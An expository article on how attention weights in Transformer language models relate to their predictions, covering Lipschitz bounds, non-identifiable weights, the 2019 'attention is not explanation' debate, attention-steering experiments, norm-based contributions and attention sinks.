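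Dividing by the length $|x|$ preserves only the vector's direction. If a change in the weights adds a shift of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 10, the vector turns by about 6 degrees. If the vector has length 100, it turns by about 0.6 degrees, and the next layer receives a much smaller change. A shift along the vector's own direction disappears. The same change in one head's weights can therefore have very different effects, depending on what the model has already stored at that position.

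Later layers can enlarge or shrink the change. They compute new queries, keys and values from the altered vector, so their attention weights change too. If each of 12 layers can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 1.5, the whole stack could enlarge it by a factor of up to about 130. The actual growth is usually smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Castin and colleagues note that for feed-forward networks, such theoretical limits appear to be much larger than the true values.

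*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) illustrates damping with a classification task in which any single input token was enough to determine the label, so a model could solve it with any pattern of attention. Softmax training was expected to concentrate the weights on a few tokens, so the experiment tested whether changing one token could flip the answer. In a Transformer with one layer and one head, changing one token easily flipped it. Adding heads and layers weakened the effect, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. The test changed the input rather than the weights alone, but it shows how other heads can counteract an error in one head.

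Text generation can amplify a tiny shift in the margin. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so one flipped word near the start can lead to a different passage.

### How far can attention amplify a change in its input?

The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the smallest number *K* such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than *K* times that amount. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This holds for every usual way of measuring the size of a vector, provided the head's matrices are not zero.

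Their proof is easiest to follow with single numbers in place of vectors. Let the score between two positions be the product of their inputs, and let one position have an input of 0. All its scores are then 0, so it weights every position equally and outputs the average input. When its input moves slightly away from 0, its scores begin to differ, and they differ more if the other inputs are more spread out. The slope of the output includes the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit.

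For example, with inputs of 0, 10 and −10, the first position outputs 0. Changing its input from 0 to 0.01 raises its output to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in input. With inputs of 0, 100 and −100, the same change raises the output to about 57.5 and doubles the weight on the largest input from 0.33 to 0.67.

The theorem concerns changes in the inputs, which alter both the weights and the value vectors they multiply. It shows that a barely noticeable change in the input can cause a large change in the weights. It does not imply that a small change in the weights alone can have an unlimited effect. When the value vectors are held fixed, a head's output is linear in its weights, and the earlier bound applies.

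The lack of a global Lipschitz constant also depends on unbounded inputs, which real models don't have. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many inputs, so *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) does not consider the need for a bound a significant limitation in practice. Normalization also keeps the vectors that enter attention within a region whose size depends only on the model's learned parameters. Within any bounded region, ordinary attention does have a Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues also designed a variant that has one on all inputs of a given length. It computes scores from the distance between queries and keys rather than their dot product, and uses the same matrix for both. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have found local bounds for standard attention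 but no global one.

A finite Lipschitz constant can still be large. Castin and colleagues proved that for inputs of bounded size, it grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens, and that some specially constructed inputs reach this rate. They also measured the local constant, which describes sensitivity around one particular input, on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, a language model, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so making a text ten times as long made attention about 1.8 times as sensitive, compared with 3.2 times at the worst-case rate. In the pretrained GPT-2, it could grow faster than the square root, apparently because the model's normalized vectors were larger in longer texts.

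Yudin and colleagues' limit on the local constant has separate parts for two ways a changed input can alter a head's output. First, the existing weights pass on the changed vectors. Second, the weights themselves change, and the part of the limit that covers this contains the softmax factor described above. That factor shrinks when every row of weights is concentrated on a single position, so such a head responds little to small changes in the scores. All these constants describe the most damaging direction of change, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary change of wording, which may move the output far less.

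### Experiments that raise attention on purpose

To make language models follow instructions more reliably, researchers have tested changing the attention weights directly. They add a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* notes that this is equivalent to multiplying those tokens' weights by a fixed factor and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1.

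Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, measured the total share of attention that each head gave to the instructions at each step. If the share was below 10 per cent, their method, SpotLight, added the logarithm of the ratio of 10 per cent to the current share to the instructions' attention scores. A head that gave the instructions 4 per cent would then give them 9.4 per cent. They applied this to every head in every layer, without retraining the models.

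They tested seven models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. A response passes only if it follows all the instructions in the prompt.

| Model | Unmodified | With SpotLight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 51% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41% | 48% |
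| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49% | 55% |

The gains range from 5 to 11 percentage points, an average relative gain of about 18 per cent. On ManyIFEval, a harder test with ten instructions per prompt, pass rates rose from 10–21 per cent to 13–28 per cent, an average relative gain of about 34 per cent. Venkateswaran and Contractor report an average improvement of 26 per cent, which matches the two tests taken together. When they used the method to emphasise the two relevant facts in questions that came with ten paragraphs of text, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

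The gains depended on changing many heads together. When Venkateswaran and Contractor changed one head, or all the heads, in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model often did worse than with no change. Changing one head in every layer helped, and changing all heads in all layers helped most. We would expect this if many modest shifts add up, as they do across the senses of a Backpack, but the experiment didn't trace the shifts through the network.

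Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added the same constant to the instructions' attention scores in every head and layer of Llama-3-8B, regardless of how much attention the instructions already received. Compared with only including the instruction in the prompt, this raised the success rate from 69 to 88 per cent on tasks that asked for an emotional tone, and from 86 to 92.5 per cent on tasks that asked for a persona. Question answering stayed at 62.5 per cent. Success at avoiding toxic text went from 64 to 62 per cent, well within the margin of error.

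Some of these changes were large. Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the multiplier for each task between 1 and 20. If the instructions start with 5 per cent of a head's attention, a multiplier of 3 raises this to about 14 per cent, but a multiplier of 20 raises it to 51 per cent. They also re-tested SpotLight, which did even better on emotional tone, at 93 per cent, but reduced success on personas from 86 to 79 per cent. When SpotLight steered a model towards sadness with a target share of 40 per cent, the model expressed its sorrow and ignored the question of how it defined art. Because the weights must still sum to 1, giving the instructions more attention leaves less for the rest of the prompt, which can harm the response.

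A third method, from *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), edits the keys of chosen tokens to raise their attention scores. The paper reports significantly better results than strong existing methods on standard steering tests. Editing a token's key changes where a head takes information from but doesn't change the token's value vector in that layer, so any initial effect of the edit must come through the attention weights.

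Together these experiments show that modest increases in attention, repeated across a model, can change what it writes. They are weaker evidence about changes too small to notice. An increase from 4 to 9 per cent would be visible in a plot of a single head, and all three methods push the weights in a direction the researchers chose for its likely effect. A useful control would be to raise attention to irrelevant parts of the prompt by the same amount, but Venkateswaran and Contractor leave this to future work. Their pass rates also don't measure how close each response was to passing before attention was added. Most prompts kept the same result, as we would expect if the added attention mattered mainly where the model was already near the line between passing and failing. On some requirements, such as being helpful, the added attention brought no improvement.

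## Why can large changes in the weights leave the prediction the same?

Large changes in the weights can leave the prediction the same because of the same arithmetic that lets small changes flip it. In the invented example with "smiles" and "smile", moving a fifth of the weight from one word to another had no effect because both words favoured the singular verb equally. This can happen even when no two positions are that similar. If a head reads more positions than its value vectors have entries, there are nearly always other weights that give the same output.

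### Different weights, same output

Take a head that reads four positions and whose value vectors have only two entries. The numbers are invented.

| Position | Value vector | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| **Output** | | **(0.5, 0.5)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

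A plot of the first set of weights would highlight positions 1 and 4, and a plot of the second would highlight positions 2 and 3. Both sets give the same head output, so every later layer receives the same input and the prediction cannot change.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that the same thing can happen in any Transformer if the text is long enough. Let the rows of a matrix $T$ be the vectors that the head can pass on, one for each position, and let the row vector $a$ hold the weights. The output is then $aT$. If another row vector $n$ satisfies $nT=0$, adding it to the weights has no effect:

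$$(a+n)\,T=aT+nT=aT$$

In the table, $n$ is (−0.48, 0.48, 0.48, −0.48). The vectors with this property form the null space of $T$. With $d_s$ positions and value vectors of $d_v$ entries, at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The null space therefore has at least $d_s-d_v$ dimensions when $d_s$ is larger than $d_v$. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights *identifiable* if the head's output determines them uniquely, which it does not in this case.

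The new weights must also be a possible softmax output, so they must be positive and sum to 1. The sum stays at 1 only if the entries of $n$ sum to 0, which removes at most one more dimension. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so alternatives exist for texts of 66 tokens or more, and a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change. Because the original softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive, and the step can grow until one of the weights reaches zero.

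How far the weights can move depends on where they start. If the four weights in the table were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, none of them could move by more than 0.01. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that when one position has nearly all the weight, the range of alternative weights may be very small. But concentrated weights don't always have this effect. If the values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, the weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 give an output of 0, and so do 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The middle value is the average of the other two, so moving weight from it to them in equal shares doesn't change the output.

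Preserving a choice between two words is even easier, because the choice depends only on the margin. If the margin is linear in the weights, a change to the weights has to preserve only their sum and the margin. With 20 positions, the weights can therefore change in 18 independent directions, however many entries the value vectors have. Even in Chen and Kim's four-word sentences, where the weights for each of the Backpack's 16 senses must keep their own sum, at least 47 independent changes would leave the margin between "smile" and "smiles" unchanged. Many other changes would move the margin without changing its sign, so the model would still choose the same verb.

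### Could the model have produced those weights?

A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce every set of weights that would give the same output. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the null-space argument does not account for this. The head multiplies its queries by its keys to get a square table of attention scores for all pairs of positions. If each key has 64 entries, at most 64 rows of this table can be linearly independent, however long the text is.

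Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer to classify film reviews and selected reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights that left the head's output unchanged, then calculated the scores needed to produce them. Every table required scores with more than 64 independent rows, so 64-dimensional queries and keys could not have produced it.

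However, Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives by combining null-space directions at random, and a random table nearly always has as many independent rows as its size allows. A more selective search might find alternatives that a head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, but still not unique.

The objection matters more for whether a trained head could ever show different weights for the same text than for whether the output depended on the particular weights we see. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.49 on position 4, and another set of weights with only 0.01 there gives the same output. The output then did not require a high weight on position 4, even if no query could have produced the other set.

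Moving weight between two very similar value vectors changes the output only slightly, even in a short text where the rows of $T$ may still be independent. In one model variant, Bhardwaj and colleagues enlarged the value vectors to 512 entries, which could have kept the rows independent for texts of up to 512 tokens, but the rows remained independent only up to about 380 tokens. They attribute this to words that often occur together and so have similar vectors.

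To find out how much of a real model's attention has no effect, Brunner and colleagues split BERT's attention weights into a part in the null space and a remainder they call *effective attention*. On Wikipedia passages shorter than 64 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical. The correlation between them fell as the passages grew to 128 tokens. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at a marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared from the effective attention.

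Effective attention is harder to read as shares, because its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a projection that preserves the sum, and they claim that its weights are never negative. But they can be negative even in simple cases. For example, if three positions pass on the values 1, 0 and −1 with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projected weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

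### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) used experiments to raise the same problem in *Attention is not Explanation*, a few months before the null-space proof appeared. They mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and an output layer turns the sum into an answer. They used seven classification datasets (including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries), four question-answering datasets, and one dataset in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related.

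Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output when they deleted the word. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 in recurrent networks. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler model, where each word's vector did not depend on its neighbours. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in recurrent networks because they mix information from different words before the attention layer.

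Next, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, keeping the word vectors fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small, even for texts where one word had a large weight. For example, the model put a high weight on "waste" in a negative film review and gave the review a score of 0.01, which means it was almost certain that the review was negative. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of 0.006.

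Jain and Wallace also searched, text by text, for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. For many texts, they found weights that came close to this maximum. For the negative review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a score of 0.01. They argue that "was" and "waste" cannot both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either word would be misleading.

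The main exception was the task of recognising from a discharge summary whether a patient had diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes very reliably, so the prediction changes if those words lose their attention weight.

The limit of 0.01 also allows more change than it seems to, because it applies to probabilities. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts a model's logit by 0.04, while moving from 0.001 to 0.011 shifts it by 2.4, about 60 times as much, and still passes the test. Some of the alternative weights for confident predictions may therefore have changed the logit substantially while barely changing the probability.

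Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the search for other weights. The search treats the weights as free numbers, although the part of the network that computes them was trained together with the rest, and it finds a separate solution for each text. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words, so about that many weights produce a single number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that other weights could produce it too. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

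Their first experiment tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained versions of the model that gave every word the same weight, and compared these with the ordinary model by F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
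| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

For the last three datasets, equal weights were almost as good as learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded the two news datasets from their other experiments.

They then trained the ordinary model with eight random seeds, which determine its starting values, to see how much the weights vary when no one tries to change them. The weights varied surprisingly little on the SST reviews but widely on discharge summaries without diabetes. It is therefore less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those summaries.

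Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained a complete second model for each dataset to match the original model's outputs while putting its attention weights elsewhere. This adversary had to use one set of parameters for all texts, whereas the earlier search found new weights for each text separately. On all four datasets, they found adversaries whose F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original model's and whose attention weights had an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the original's. Moving 58 to 74 per cent of the weight to entirely different words would produce divergences of this size.

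Pushing the weights further apart affected the F1 score differently across datasets. On the IMDb reviews, an adversary with a divergence of 0.615 still scored 0.905, while on the diabetes data, a divergence of 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. Most of the results supported the claim that the weights are easy to manipulate, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the text-by-text search had made manipulation look considerably easier than it is.

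Finally, they tested whether the attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simpler network that processes each word separately, and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for each text. The table shows its F1 scores with different weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
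| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were the most useful on three datasets and practically tied for first on the anaemia dataset. On both sets of film reviews, the adversary's weights were less useful than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary training teaches the attention layer something about which words matter.

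This experiment measures how useful the weights are to another model, which is different from faithfulness. The IMDb adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, while the simpler network's score fell to 0.700 when it used the same weights. A recurrent network can carry information from "waste" to the vectors of neighbouring words, so an adversary may put its weight on "was" and still detect the reviewer's verdict. Its weights would then correctly show which vectors it used, and would mislead only a reader who assumed that each vector represented its labelled word alone.

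Jain and Wallace showed that the output of an attention-based classifier often doesn't determine its attention weights. A plot of the weights alone therefore can't support the claim that the model gave its answer because it attended to certain words. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, and that learned weights contain information about the words. But they also trained an adversarial model that reached nearly the same outputs with very different weights, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

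*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also questions the adversary. It argues that rewarding the adversary for repeating the original model's mistakes pushes it towards similar patterns in the data, and so towards similar weights. It adds that a high divergence may mean that the adversary's weights are another valid explanation of the same answer.

Whether the method works may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it did not produce different weights when tried on question answering and on judging how sentences are related.

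Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction may be especially easy to find in classification tasks. Naim and Asher point out that a film review can contain several passages that would each be enough to classify it, so a high weight on any one of them leads to the same answer. They consider this harmless in itself, but it rules out the claim that different weights would have changed the answer.

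### The same model, trained again

To study variation between training runs in more detail, Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each model ten times with identical settings but different random seeds. They used recurrent networks and convolutional networks (which process short stretches of text at a time) on largely the same datasets as Jain and Wallace. The accuracy of the convolutional networks had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, but on average 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words differed between runs. In one example, two networks classified the same text correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Experiments with 100 seeds showed similar patterns.

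These differences are between models, whereas the null-space argument concerns one model with its vectors held fixed. Two models may have learned different ways of recognising a negative review, and each set of attention weights could be faithful to its own model. The variation is therefore a problem mainly when someone uses a single training run to support a general claim, such as that classifiers of this kind rely on the word "waste".

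Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in explanations that don't use attention, namely gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. This suggests that much of the variation comes from what the networks learned. Averaging the networks' parameters during training reduced the variation for all three kinds of explanation.

### Raising attention to function words

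The 2019 experiments used small classifiers. Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya ran a related test on language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer, to find out whether these tokens help a model use earlier context because of the attention they receive.

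They report that attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B at the highest setting. The effects on their outcome measure were small or inconsistent.

| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 percentage points |
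| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens, average harm of 0.3 points at 40–90 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya describe the overall effect on OPT-1.3B as approximately zero and the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B as preliminary. That harm could easily be noise, because it was measured with two seeds and was greatest with a constant of only 0.1, which raises a token's weight relative to the others by about 10 per cent. All the models are small by current standards, with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

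It is also uncertain how much the intervention changed the attention. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, where the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These increases are small for a constant of 2, which multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without it. The starting value for OPT-1.3B is also the same as its average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may not have isolated the function words. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, something else might have absorbed the added attention.

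The outcome measure is unclear too. The paper reports the effects in percentage points of "degradation", but its only formula for degradation describes how attention itself declines with distance. The results are therefore only weak evidence that large changes in attention leave predictions unchanged, though they are compatible with that claim.

In a separate experiment that measured predictions directly, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the correct name ranked above the other three. As the distance to the relevant fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, the success rate rose from 36 to 84 per cent in OPT-1.3B and from 35.5 to 58.5 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Yet average attention to a token 80 positions back was lower than to one five positions back, by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Average attention was a poor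 guide to what the models could retrieve, although changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

Dangal and Shakya also cite the difference between the two models as evidence that the decline in attention doesn't matter. But OPT-1.3B, whose attention declines less, retrieved more names, which is what we would expect if the decline did matter.

### Why small changes can still matter

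A large change in the weights can have no effect while a small change has a large one, because the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Suppose, in another invented example, that a head gives "the" and "of" a weight of 0.2 each and spreads the remaining 0.6 over other words. Each unit of weight adds 11 to the margin if it is on "the", subtracts 9 if it is on "of", and adds 1 if it is on any other word. The margin is then 2.2 − 1.8 + 0.6 = 1.

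Adding 2 to the attention scores of both "the" and "of" raises their combined weight from 0.40 to 0.83. The margin stays at exactly 1, because the two words still have equal weights and their average effect is the same as that of the other words. Moving 0.06 of weight from "the" to "of", about a seventh of the first change, lowers the margin by 1.2 and flips the prediction.

The same reasoning may explain why adding a constant to the scores of an instruction changed what models wrote, while doing the same for function words had little reported effect. The words of an instruction tend to favour the same kind of response, so their effects add up. Function words play many different roles in a text, so their effects may largely cancel when a model attends more to all of them.

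Random changes to the weights are also unlikely to be in the direction that most affects the prediction. In a text of 179 words, the weights can change in 178 independent directions while still summing to 1. If the margin is linear in the weights, only one of these directions affects it, so a random change typically moves the margin only about one-thirteenth (1/√178) as far as a change of the same overall size in that direction. Shuffling the weights is not perfectly random in this sense, but it isn't biased towards that direction either.

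Chen and Kim's weight transfers changed the weights in a direction that the model uses to choose the verb. A small change in that direction can reverse a prediction that would survive most random shuffles.

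## Why is a high weight not the same as a large contribution?

A position's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by a vector, so a position with a high weight can still contribute little if that vector is very short. Many heads in language models put most of their weight on a position that contributes almost nothing. In deeper layers, even a large contribution from a position may have little to do with the word at that position.

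### The length of the weighted vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a simple correction for short vectors. Applying a head's value and output matrices to the vector $x_j$ at position *j* gives $f(x_j)$, which is what the head would add to the model's main vector if it put all its weight on that position:

$$f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)\,W^O,\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

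Here $b^V$ is a learned constant, and $y_i$ is what the head adds at position *i*. Kobayashi and colleagues compare positions by the length, or norm, of $a_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of by $a_{ij}$ alone. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.6, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 8 adds one of length 1.6.

They measured these lengths in BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22 per cent of their mean. In the head with the widest relative spread, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. So for two ordinary words in an average head, the weights alone give a rough idea of which word adds the longer vector.

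Attention weights are a much worse guide to contribution for BERT's special tokens than for most other tokens. The separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph, receives a very large share of the attention, but its weighted vectors are mostly short. With all 144 heads pooled, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. It was −0.34 for the token that opens the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. The −0.69 partly reflects differences between heads, because those that put the most weight on the separator tend to give it the shortest vectors.

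BERT also tends to give common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and weight was only 0.06. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Rarer words therefore do tend to get slightly higher weights, but the heavy weights on special tokens and punctuation had hidden this.

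### Does adjusting for length give better answers?

Translation offers a test with known answers, because people who know both languages can say which German word corresponds to each English word. Researchers can then try to recover this alignment from a translation model's attention. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English Transformer with five random seeds. For each English word, they selected the German word with the highest attention weight and, separately, the one with the longest weighted vector, then compared both selections with a reference alignment.

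Each set of weights could be matched with either the English word the model had just read or the one it was about to write. When the model has just read "a" and is about to write "student", its early layers attend to "ein" (a) and its later layers to "Schüler" (student). The experiment therefore tested both matchings. The table shows the alignment error rate, where lower is better.

| Weights matched with | Layers | Highest weight | Longest weighted vector |
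|---|---|---|---|
| Word being written | Average | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Word being written | Best | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| Word just read | Average | 68.5% | 60.4% |
| Word just read | Best | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Adjusting for vector length lowered the error by about 5 to 8 percentage points in every row. The best result fell between the error rates of two dedicated alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which received high weights but had short vectors. However, in the best layers, matching the weights with the word just read reduced the error by 16 to 18 points, more than the adjustment did.

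Finding the best layer normally requires the reference alignment. When the researchers used the word just read, the best layer was the one with the longest weighted vectors, which suggests a way to choose a layer without a reference. But choosing a layer this way led to an error rate of 83.0 per cent when they used the word being written, so the method isn't reliable in general.

The adjustment makes less difference when another network learns how to use the weights. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier to find hallucinated passages, where a language model adds claims that its source text contradicts or doesn't support. They had Llama-3-8B read each text along with its source, and recorded three statistics for every token in every head: the average attention the token received, how evenly that attention was spread,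 and how evenly the attention it gave was spread. They calculated these from either raw or length-adjusted weights. The table compares the classifier's F1 scores, out of 100, with those of a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to mark the passages directly.

| Type of text | Raw weights | Length-adjusted weights | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 56.3 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Descriptions of data | 55.3 | 55.2 | 50.4 |
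| News summaries | 42.7 | 44.5 | 41.6 |

Only 204 of the 900 test summaries contain a hallucination, so a gain of 1.8 points is weak evidence for the adjustment. The classifier may not need the adjustment, because it can learn during training which heads tend to have misleadingly high weights, but a person looking at a plot doesn't have that training. The scores also measure only how well hallucinations are detected. Llama-3-8B did not write the texts, so even if its attention shows where the mistakes are, it cannot explain why other models made them.

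### What a length leaves out

A vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose a head adds the vector (3, 0) from one position, (−3, 0) from another and (0, 0.5) from a third. The first two are each six times as long as the third, but they cancel out, so the head's output is the same as if only the third position had contributed. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the margin between the two words of interest.

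The length also includes any part that the vectors at all positions share, such as the constant $b^VW^O$ in the formula. Because the weights sum to 1, the head adds this shared part in full whatever the weights are. If $f(x_j)$ is (10, 1) at one position and (10, −1) at another, both vectors have a length of about 10, but moving weight between them changes only the second entry of the output. The norm is therefore most useful for spotting positions that add very little, since a large norm does not show that the position affected the output.

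### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an *attention sink*, a position that draws much of the attention from many other positions regardless of its meaning. In most language models the sink is the first token, often a marker that opens every text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention on average in sequences of 64 tokens.

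| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sinks also appear in random sequences, where the first token's meaning cannot explain the attention it receives. They disappear in three of the models when the text repeats a single token, because those models then compute the same vector at every position. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its first token stays distinct.

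*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter threshold of 80 per cent. Even so, 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B had a sink on the first token, as did 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. In models like these, a plot of attention averaged over all heads mainly shows the sink.

One reason is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add at a position still has to put its weight somewhere. It can keep its output small by attending to a position with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head changes the main vector substantially after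 an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

Gu and colleagues found a similar combination in LLaMA3-8B. From about the second layer on, the first token's main vector is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. They can be short because normalization removes the main vector's overall length before the head applies its matrices. The short key still gets a high attention score because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

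*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the sink and the long main vector appear at the same layer, and takes this as a sign that the long vector triggers the sink, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The exact mechanism seems to vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2, and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of these components.

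### Does softmax make sinks necessary?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for at least one kind of task. The input is an opening marker followed by random vectors, one of which carries a trigger signal. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

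If a position without the trigger put substantial weight on ordinary tokens, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to vectors close to zero to keep the output at zero. It cannot do this, because at the trigger the head must pass on the content of the same kind of token. At positions without the trigger, the head therefore has to put its weight on the opening marker, which has no content. As the largest error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its weight on the marker approaches 1 at every such position. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

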